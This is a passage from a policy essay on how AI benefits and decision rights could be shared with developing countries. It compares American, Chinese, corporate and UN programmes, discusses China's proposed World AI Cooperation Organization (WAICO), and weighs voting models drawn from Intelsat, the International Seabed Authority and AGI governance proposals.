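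Trump's own programme began with an executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. American companies propose packages of chips, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department picks the best packages, which get priority for federal loans, guarantees and other support. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Basu quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

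A loan that lets Ghana buy a data centre it could not otherwise afford is useful whatever the lender's motive. But Ghana would have to repay it, and would have no say in which packages the US government supports. Replacement chips would still have to meet American export rules.

### China's training places and free models

In October 2023, China's President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that called for equal rights to develop AI but came with no fund. China followed it with a capacity-building plan in September 2024, promising ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. China and Zambia also lead a UN group on capacity-building. According to Basu, its members include eighty countries and UN bodies.

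In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), released the same day, calls AI an international public good. A year later 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO.

Xi made more specific promises the day after the signing. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He said China would also develop AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. If China spread the training places evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get roughly eight a year, which could make a real difference to a small ministry but would not create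 an AI industry.

The more valuable benefit may be AI models that anyone can download without joining anything. On the eve of Xi's speech, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Claude models, and cost much less to run than the leading American systems.

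Basu thinks Beijing would keep some control over the technology it shares. A Chinese model might censor material about the right to protest, for example, wherever people used it. Basu also notes that Huawei holds critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several Asian, African and Latin American countries, which gives Beijing leverage over them. Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to install than Western equipment, so a government may reasonably decide to accept Beijing's influence in exchange.

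### What the companies offer

OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, offers governments help building data centres, versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, and money for local start-ups. OpenAI said it would coordinate the deals with the US government. It also wanted partner countries to invest in Stargate, its network of giant data centres, so some money would flow from the recipients to the company. Two wealthy countries, the United Arab Emirates and Norway, were among the first to agree to host data centres.

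Google's largest comparable gift is a $120 million fund for AI education and training, announced in September 2024, which it distributes through non-profit groups. In February 2026, Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to the Global South, and that it had put more than $8 billion into data centres serving countries there in its previous financial year. Microsoft expects a return on most of this investment, so much of it is not benefit sharing, though it may do more for AI access than any of the gifts.

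Anthropic's offer to Rwanda is much smaller. Under a three-year memorandum signed in February 2026, the company supplies 2,000 Claude licences for teachers, training for public servants and credits for developers. The agreement also covers health work, which is supposed to serve goals Rwanda had already set, such as eliminating cervical cancer. This gives the Rwandan government more influence over the project than most recipients have, but it has no influence over Claude itself.

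### The UN fund and the New Delhi summit

António Guterres used the New Delhi summit to set a target of $3 billion for the UN's proposed global fund on AI. It would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and governments have yet to settle who would run it. (The proposed windfall funds are further still from having money to spend.)

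Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. They could agree partly because it required little of them. Its charter on spreading AI more widely is voluntary, and so are the promises leading developers made at the summit to publish more about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

The table compares the main offers. Few givers have published totals for what has arrived.

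| Programme | What it offers | Pledged and delivered | Who chooses projects | What the recipient must accept | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Credits, models, training, data | Over $100 million pledged; delivery unclear | State Department and companies | Each company's terms | Any giver, for its own part |
| American AI export programme | Loans and support for buying American AI | No fixed sum | Companies propose, US officials select | Repayment and US export rules | US government or the supplier |
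| Xi's July 2026 promises | Training, regional centres, weather warnings | 5,000 places over five years; too early to judge | China, with partner governments | Few published conditions | China |
| WAICO | Training, joint research, matching suppliers with users | No budget yet | A council of members | Yearly contributions | A member can leave on a year's notice |
| OpenAI for Countries | Data centres, ChatGPT, start-up money | Varies by deal | OpenAI and the partner government | Investment, company terms, US export rules | OpenAI or the US government |
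| Google's training fund | AI education | $120 million pledged; delivery unclear | Google and non-profits | Grant conditions | Google |
| Microsoft's investment plan | Data centres, internet access, training | $50 billion by 2030; over $8 billion in one year | Microsoft | Usually, paying for the service | Microsoft or the US government |
| Anthropic in Rwanda | Claude licences, credits, training | No sum published | Anthropic and Rwanda | Company terms | Either side, or the US government |
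| UN fund (proposed) | Skills, data, computing power | $3 billion target | Undecided | Undecided | Donors, by not paying |
| New Delhi commitments | Shared tools, usage data, tests in more languages | No sum | Each signatory | Nothing binding | Any signatory, for its own part |

### AI in Nairobi's clinics

One of the better-studied projects is in Kenya, where OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to an OpenAI model during a patient's visit. The tool shows no warning if it finds no problem, a yellow warning for a possible concern, and a red one for something serious, such as a dangerous prescription. The clinician then decides what to do.

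*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, and colleagues, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better, so the study did not show that the tool improved patients' health.

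The tool did little at first. Clinicians often ignored its red warnings until Penda's managers began coaching them and tracking how they responded. OpenAI could not have done that from San Francisco, so the clinics deserve much of the credit for the improvement.

OpenAI and Penda both took part in that study, so it is not independent evidence. The World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) is closer to independent, though it tested a different use of AI. For six weeks, secondary school pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions with a teacher. Pupils picked at random to attend scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, AI and digital skills. That is a large gain for such a short course, but the other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of it may have come from the teachers rather than Copilot.

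OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have since promised $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 a clinic. In a project like Penda's, the clinic controls how staff use the tool and can switch to another supplier's model. OpenAI sets the price and decides when to retire its model, and the US government can stop OpenAI from supplying it.

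### Nineteen days without two models

That last power affected people outside the United States on 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department order under export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The order made no exception for allies. British customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, although their government had helped test its safeguards. Foreign customers had no notice of the order and no vote on it, and could only wait for Anthropic and the US government to resolve the matter.

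The damage was probably limited, because both models were too new for many hospitals or ministries to depend on them, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that Rwanda's teachers had used for three years would do much more harm. Such an order would also be harder to predict than a cut in aid, which normally goes through a budget first.

Zhang argues in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) that access to AI has become a policy tool, and that governments increasingly settle questions that markets used to decide. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that Washington's changing rules may make China look like the more stable partner. About two weeks after Anthropic's models came back, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which no government can switch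 off once a country has downloaded it and has enough chips to run it.

### New limits from both sides

A country with its own data centre can still lose customers or chips because of a decision in Washington. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been going abroad to rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. A Malaysian data centre that depends on such customers must now get a licence, find other customers or do without the latest American chips.

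The rule may also affect countries that buy nothing from the United States. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all of this computing power. A government that relies on Moonshot's Kimi would keep the version it had but wait longer for the next.

China has also begun to write limits, and a draft of 16 October 2026 would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, so it could limit what a foreign government runs on its own machines. It would not cover use through a website, an app or an API, which is the kind of access the American order cut off in June. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would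 get simpler licences. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export.

Until China adopts a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. The draft therefore does not remove anyone's access to Kimi K3, but it would give Beijing a say over some future models that companies might want to share. In the summer, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted reports that Beijing was considering such restrictions, although the heads of Chinese AI companies said no official had pressed them to close their models.

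Chinese companies might stop giving models away even if their government wanted them to continue. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* predicts that China will stay committed to openness for now, but that the conditions behind that policy may not last. One of those conditions is money. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, points out that a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can use free, and that Chinese developers may lack the profits to keep competing.

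### Playing one supplier against another

Developing countries are usually better off with two unreliable AI suppliers than with one. Zhang thinks most of them want to avoid choosing between the United States and China so that they can take affordable AI and investment from both. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, told the Shanghai conference in July that his country was ready to develop AI with other countries, "including China". Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have both joined WAICO and backed the Finnish–Norwegian call for stronger oversight of frontier AI.

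A second offer improves the terms of the first, much as a local system would. Suppose American AI services are worth 60 to Kenya, and a Chinese company offers services worth 50 on terms that reduce Kenya's gain by 5. Kenya can gain 45 from the Chinese offer, so it should refuse any American terms that reduce its gain by more than 15.

The advantage shrinks as a country comes to depend on one supplier. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, warns that developers who build applications on Chinese models, and train staff to use them, will find it increasingly expensive to switch. The same is true of American models. If Kenya had used American systems for years and switching would cost it 20, the Chinese offer would be worth only 25 to it, and the American company could demand up to 35.

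A supplier can also object when a country works with its rival. Vaknin, writing about Israel's interests, advises the country not to join WAICO yet, because membership could cause friction with the United States and complicate Israel's place in Pax Silica, an American-led group on chips and supply chains. Israel joined China's infrastructure bank in 2015, when the rivalry was milder. The Emirati company G42 faced a more direct choice between suppliers. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, under an arrangement that the US government helped to negotiate. Under the November chip rule, data centres in many more countries face a similar choice.

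Small, poor countries have the least to gain from this sort of bargaining, because neither side may want their business enough to compete for it. Competition improves the terms on which a country receives AI but gives it no influence over which systems exist. Competition might also make dangerous releases more likely, since a company that fears losing customers to a rival has a reason to release its next model sooner.

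### What a vote in WAICO covers

WAICO is the only existing programme that gives recipient governments a formal vote. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, but China proposed it and will host it in Shanghai.

In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later, many of them joined one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Russia, but not India or Nigeria. By November there were 38, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

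The organisation has barely begun. Its agreement takes effect after three countries have ratified it, and China's legislature was the first to do so, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) says that little is known about how the organisation will work.

The voting rules are known, and on paper they are fair to small countries. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and two thirds of them must attend. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the members present and voting, and Magliveras mentions no veto. Each country has one vote, so Dominica, with fewer than 100,000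 people, has the same voting power as China.

If all 38 countries join and attend, a proposal needs 26 votes to pass, and any 13 members can block it. China could not pass or block a proposal alone. If only 26 members attend, the minimum allowed, 18 votes would be enough to pass a proposal.

The rules work less well with very few members. Magliveras warns that if only three countries had ratified, two could hold a meeting and one vote could pass a decision. That seems true only if the other country at the meeting abstained, because two thirds of two votes is more than one. Even so, a Council of three would be a poor start for an organisation meant to represent the Global South.

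The Council would vote on matters such as these:

- It admits new members and elects its own chair each year, with attention to regional balance.
- It sets each member's yearly contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which takes less from the poorest countries.
- It decides whether to accept money from companies, other organisations and individuals.
- It can set up other bodies to carry out WAICO's work, which covers training, joint research, technical standards and matching countries that need AI with suppliers.

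Recipients in most other programmes have nothing like these decision rights, but the rights cover only the programme itself. The Council cannot stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from training or releasing a model. WAICO deals only with civilian AI and does not control most of what China gives. Xi promised the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning system in China's name, so Beijing can choose the students and the countries. Blablová thinks WAICO looks mostly like a container for work that China already does with individual countries. If she is right, the members will vote on only a small part of that work.

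Votes over the budget could matter more if the budget grew. But if China paid most of it, members would have the same problem IFAD's recipients had. They could outvote their largest donor, but it might then give less the next time. China could do this without leaving, by paying only its assessed share and sending the rest of its money through its own ministries.

China may also gain influence from the arrangement. Basu expected China to use WAICO to settle a common position among members and then take it to the UN, where 38 countries are about a fifth of the membership. The members' support has become more valuable since the September debates, in which many governments asked for a greater say over AI. Members could ask for something in return, but they would first need to agree with one another, and Brazil, Iran and Kenya have little in common.

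The other programmes give recipients less control. Rwanda can negotiate its memorandum with Anthropic and refuse to renew it. A government can reject OpenAI's terms or an American export package. A future UN fund might give developing countries seats on its board, but they would vote only on spending. None of these programmes gives recipients any right over how a company trains or releases frontier AI.

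WAICO's agreement does give other members one possible way to influence Chinese developers. Its functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding rules. Kenya could propose that Chinese developers test new models for attacks on mobile payments before releasing them, as it might also ask American developers to do. Under the voting rules Magliveras describes, China could not veto the proposal if 25 other members agreed. China could still argue that the Council had no authority to bind a member against its will, or it could give a year's notice and leave.

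## Can benefits and votes be shared together?

WAICO gives Dominica the same vote as China, but it owns almost nothing. Two older bodies combined votes with a share of something valuable. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, let its members own the satellites, divide the income and vote on how to run the system. The International Seabed Authority lets about 170 members vote on mining in the deep ocean and promises all countries a share of the royalties.

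### Paying, owning and voting in proportion

The United States could have built communications satellites alone in the early 1960s. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that it worked with other countries because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed them to accept ground stations. The United States negotiated first with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and left out developing countries partly because it expected them to want one vote per country.

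The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, published in the UK Treaty Series in 1966, took effect on 20 August 1964. It gave each member a quota, based on estimates of its telephone traffic, that set its share of the cost, ownership, returns and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Members expected to spend $200 million in total, so Ireland, with 0.35%, owed $700,000. A member needed 1.5% for a seat on the governing committee, though smaller members could combine their quotas to get one.

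With 61% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. But fourteen important matters, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. For several urgent decisions about the first satellites, the Europeans could withhold that support for only 60 days, after which the extra requirement fell to the 8.5 points that Canada, Australia and Japan could supply. In practice, according to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously.

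The American share fell as other countries joined. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the quotas, which would have left the United States with about 50.6%. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows that it based each member's share on how much that member used the satellites, and that no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board. By the 1980s the American share was roughly a quarter.

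Important Board decisions normally needed the support of at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could prevent that majority. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

Small members gained some rights that did not depend on their investment. Five of them from the same region could share a Board seat however little they had paid in, although the number of these seats was limited. Every country also had one vote in an Assembly, so when Ghana joined in December 1973, its vote there counted as much as that of the United States. The Assembly could decide on amendments and hear complaints, but it could only make recommendations on general policy, and the Board chose the satellites.

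Members got a good service for their money. COMSAT (1978), the American company that managed the system, reported that about 120 countries and territories used it full-time, compared with five countries that had access in 1965. The price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less, though new undersea cables probably helped. Members could also use inventions from jointly funded work on the satellites without paying royalties. Everyone paid the same rate for the same kind of service, which kept prices down in poor countries.

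That protection weakened once rich members had alternatives. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and the Cold War reason for serving poor countries disappeared. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, largely because rich countries no longer supported the old arrangement.

### The same shares under different voting rules

Intelsat's members could have had far more or far less influence with the same shares, depending on the share of votes needed for a decision. Suppose four members own a project. One holds 61% and the others hold 13% each, so the three small members together collect 39% of the profit under any voting threshold. If a decision needs 51% of the votes, the large member decides everything alone. If it needs 75%, the large member has to persuade two of the others.

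The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this difference. Calculating it involves listing every group of members that could pass a decision and counting how often each member is essential, meaning that the group could not pass the decision without that member. A member's power is its count divided by the total for all members.

With a 75% rule, a decision passes if the large member and at least two of the three small members support it. Four groups meet this condition, three with two small members and one with all three. The large member is essential to all four groups. Each small member is essential to only two, because when all four members agree, any one small member could leave without changing the result. These counts add up to 10, so the large member has 40% of the power and each small member has 20%.

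| Votes needed | Who must agree | Large member's power | Each small member's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | The large member alone | 100% | 0% |
| 74% | The large member and one other | 70% | 10% |
| 75% | The large member and two others | 40% | 20% |
| 88% | All four | 25% | 25% |

The profits are the same in every row. Moving the threshold from 74% to 75% doubles each small member's power, because the large member and one small member together hold exactly 74%. A government offered 13% of an AI project should therefore examine the voting rule as carefully as the price.

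The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is unrealistic if one small member always votes with the large one. It also doesn't show that the small members, who together hold 39% of the votes, can block decisions under the stricter rules but can never pass one without the large member.

### Royalties from the deep seabed

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, urged governments to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. He feared that the countries with the best technology would take all the lumps of nickel- and cobalt-rich rock that lie on parts of it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied his principle to the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It provided for an authority that would license miners, collect payments from them and share the money, with particular attention to developing countries.

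Governments negotiated these rules during the campaign for a New International Economic Order, and the rules reflected its aims. Rich countries would have had to help finance a mining company owned by the Authority, and private miners would have had to sell it their technology. After a review, three quarters of the members could eventually have changed the mining rules for everyone. President Reagan refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out.

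A July 1994 agreement removed most of what industrial states disliked, including the compulsory sales of technology, the limits on production and the duty to finance the Authority's company. It also gave them more power to block decisions. Every member still has one vote in the Assembly, but on matters that the Council also handles, the Assembly acts on the Council's recommendations.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, describes how the Council divides its 36 members into four chambers. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters have four seats each, and developing countries have 24. An important decision needs the support of two thirds of the whole Council and no majority against it in any chamber. Three of the four large investors can therefore stop a decision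 that the other 33 members support. The rules for sharing out the money need consensus, so any Council member can block them.

Germany, Japan, Britain and France all joined after these changes, but the United States has not. President Clinton's government signed the 1994 agreement, which guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined, but the Senate has never approved it. Forethought's explanation that the United States stayed out because of the lack of weighted voting is therefore too simple.

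By early 2026 the Authority had not shared any mining royalties, because commercial mining had not begun. It had issued about 30 contracts for exploration and none for mining, and its members had not finished the mining rules or agreed how to divide the royalties. Developing countries had received some training, which companies must offer in return for exploration rights. Votes had not brought them any royalties, but had given cautious governments time to study how mining might affect the ocean.

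The United States then began creating a way for companies to mine without the Authority's approval. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. Five days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may exploit these minerals outside the convention. In July the Authority's Council asked for an investigation into whether companies with exploration contracts were keeping to their terms. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, let companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time, and The Metals Company soon filed for a larger area.

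The United States argues that it never accepted the seabed rules and that mining is a freedom of the high seas. A company working under an American permit would owe the Authority no royalties. Members could refuse to process or buy the metals, which might hurt The Metals Company, since it has worked with a smelter in Japan, a member. But their votes do not bind a country that never joined. An AI agreement without the United States or China would have the same gap, which would be much more dangerous if the missing country trained the most capable models.

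### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes offering the United States most of the control to avoid that gap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A group of governments would pay one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission.

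The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Countries that kept the rules would receive another 10% for free, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

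Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, what values to give it, and which countries are following the rules. The founders would together have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision if everyone else opposed it.

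American power could be greater still. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would hold more than two thirds of those shares. The only check on it would then be the requirement that the other founders agree, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that requirement. The founders would also have physical safeguards, such as switches to shut down the data centres. These would give the Netherlands a real say if they worked.

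Ghana would have very little influence over decisions. If every country qualified for the free equity, Ghana's share would be about 0.05% and India's about 0.9%. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board, and the plan does not mention the pooled seats that small members had at Intelsat. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so it seems that countries outside the project would get profit from the free equity but no vote. Ghana could gain a vote by joining and buying shares, but it could never change a result that the founders agreed on.

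Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the plan as a feasible improvement on one country deciding everything. This defence is reasonable in the case of Germany, which would gain a say in major decisions. Ghana would gain an income and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but it would have little power to enforce either.

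Forethought also borrows Intelsat's idea of starting with temporary terms. Governments would agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964 people expected Europe's technology to catch up, so waiting strengthened the weaker side, but with AGI, waiting might weaken that side further. Smaller members would be safer if their votes rose automatically on a fixed date.

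### Shares that anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that uses companies instead of a treaty organisation. People, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in AGI developers. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or force foreign owners to sell.

Bostrom mainly compares his plan with an AGI project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. His plan would therefore be slightly less unequal, but both would leave most people with almost nothing. He accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and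 suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

At the valuations reported for Anthropic this year, buying even 1% of the company would cost at least $15 billion. The free equity Forethought proposes would do more for a country that has nothing to invest.

Shares can also carry very different numbers of votes. Bostrom gives an example with three classes, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to key parties as founders. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 10,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, the one-vote shareholders would own 99% of the company but cast 9% of the votes.

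A pension fund in Accra can buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, and benefit if the company does well, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes with roughly a tenth of the shares. Even a shareholder with many votes would not normally vote on whether to release a model. In most American companies, shareholders elect the directors and approve a few large decisions, such as mergers, and the directors and managers make the rest.

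If the developer were a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit, a small shareholder could also sue it for neglecting that purpose. Under Delaware law, a $2 million stake in a listed company is enough to bring such a case, and most governments could afford that. But a court might be slow, and directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against the public good.

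The host government would still have the final say. Bostrom would let the US government block a release or halt development, and the government can already restrict the votes and information that foreign investors in sensitive companies receive. Foreign shareholders in Anthropic could not have stopped the June order that cut off foreign users. To make the host's promises more believable, Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries electronic keys, so that enough of them acting together could shut down the computers if the host broke its word. This strong decision right would come from holding a key, which an ordinary shareholder would not have.

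### Dividing the rights by subject

A country can have different numbers of votes on different decisions. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, the Board proposed general rules for access, capacity and charges, and each member had an equal vote on them. The Board voted by share on budgets and contracts. An AI agreement could give every member a vote on limits, such as the tests a model must pass before release. It could also give recipients most of the votes on spending shared profits. At IFAD, recipients and oil exporters together once held most of the votes. The developer, or a small board, would keep control of training, security and repairs, where wider control raises the strongest safety objections.

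Votes on AI limits should probably not depend on investment, because a country with a large share in an AI developer would share the company's incentive to approve a model that might be unsafe. Intelsat's investors could safely vote with their returns in mind because adding another communications satellite didn't put anyone in danger.

Large countries would still resist a system of one vote per country. Intelsat's rule for amendments, which Forethought summarises, offers a compromise. An amendment needed approval either from two thirds of the member states, if together they held two thirds of the investment, or from 85% of the states, regardless of investment. An AI agreement could use population instead of investment, much as the European Union does.

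Someone would also have to decide which subject a question belongs to. A developer could call a week's delay for more tests an engineering matter, and a hostile government could call every engineering choice a safety limit. At Intelsat, the Board's chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule him. An independent panel might do this better for AI if it could rule within days.

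Narrow control of operations needs no new agreement, because the companies already have it. Votes on spending need the consent of whoever provides the money. Votes on limits are much harder to get, since the United States and China would have to accept the results of votes they might lose. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and the Senate has left the seabed agreement unapproved for more than 30 years. A company could accept outside limits by contract, but its government could still overrule the company, and its rivals could ignore the limits.

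Some countries could press for this. Forethought suggests that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, and thinks such threats would be more believable if leaders expected AGI soon. But those countries might settle for seats of their own. When Intelsat was negotiated in 1964, the Europeans bargained for themselves. Small countries got equal votes in its Assembly only under the later permanent agreement, which the 1964 agreement had required members to negotiate. Ghana would want a similar written commitment to negotiate a permanent agreement.

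Another Forethought proposal would bring more countries in earlier. When AI reached an agreed level of capability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other nations to draft treaties. Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect four years after the first conference, and the seabed rules took far longer, so governments would need to have most of the text ready before the month began.
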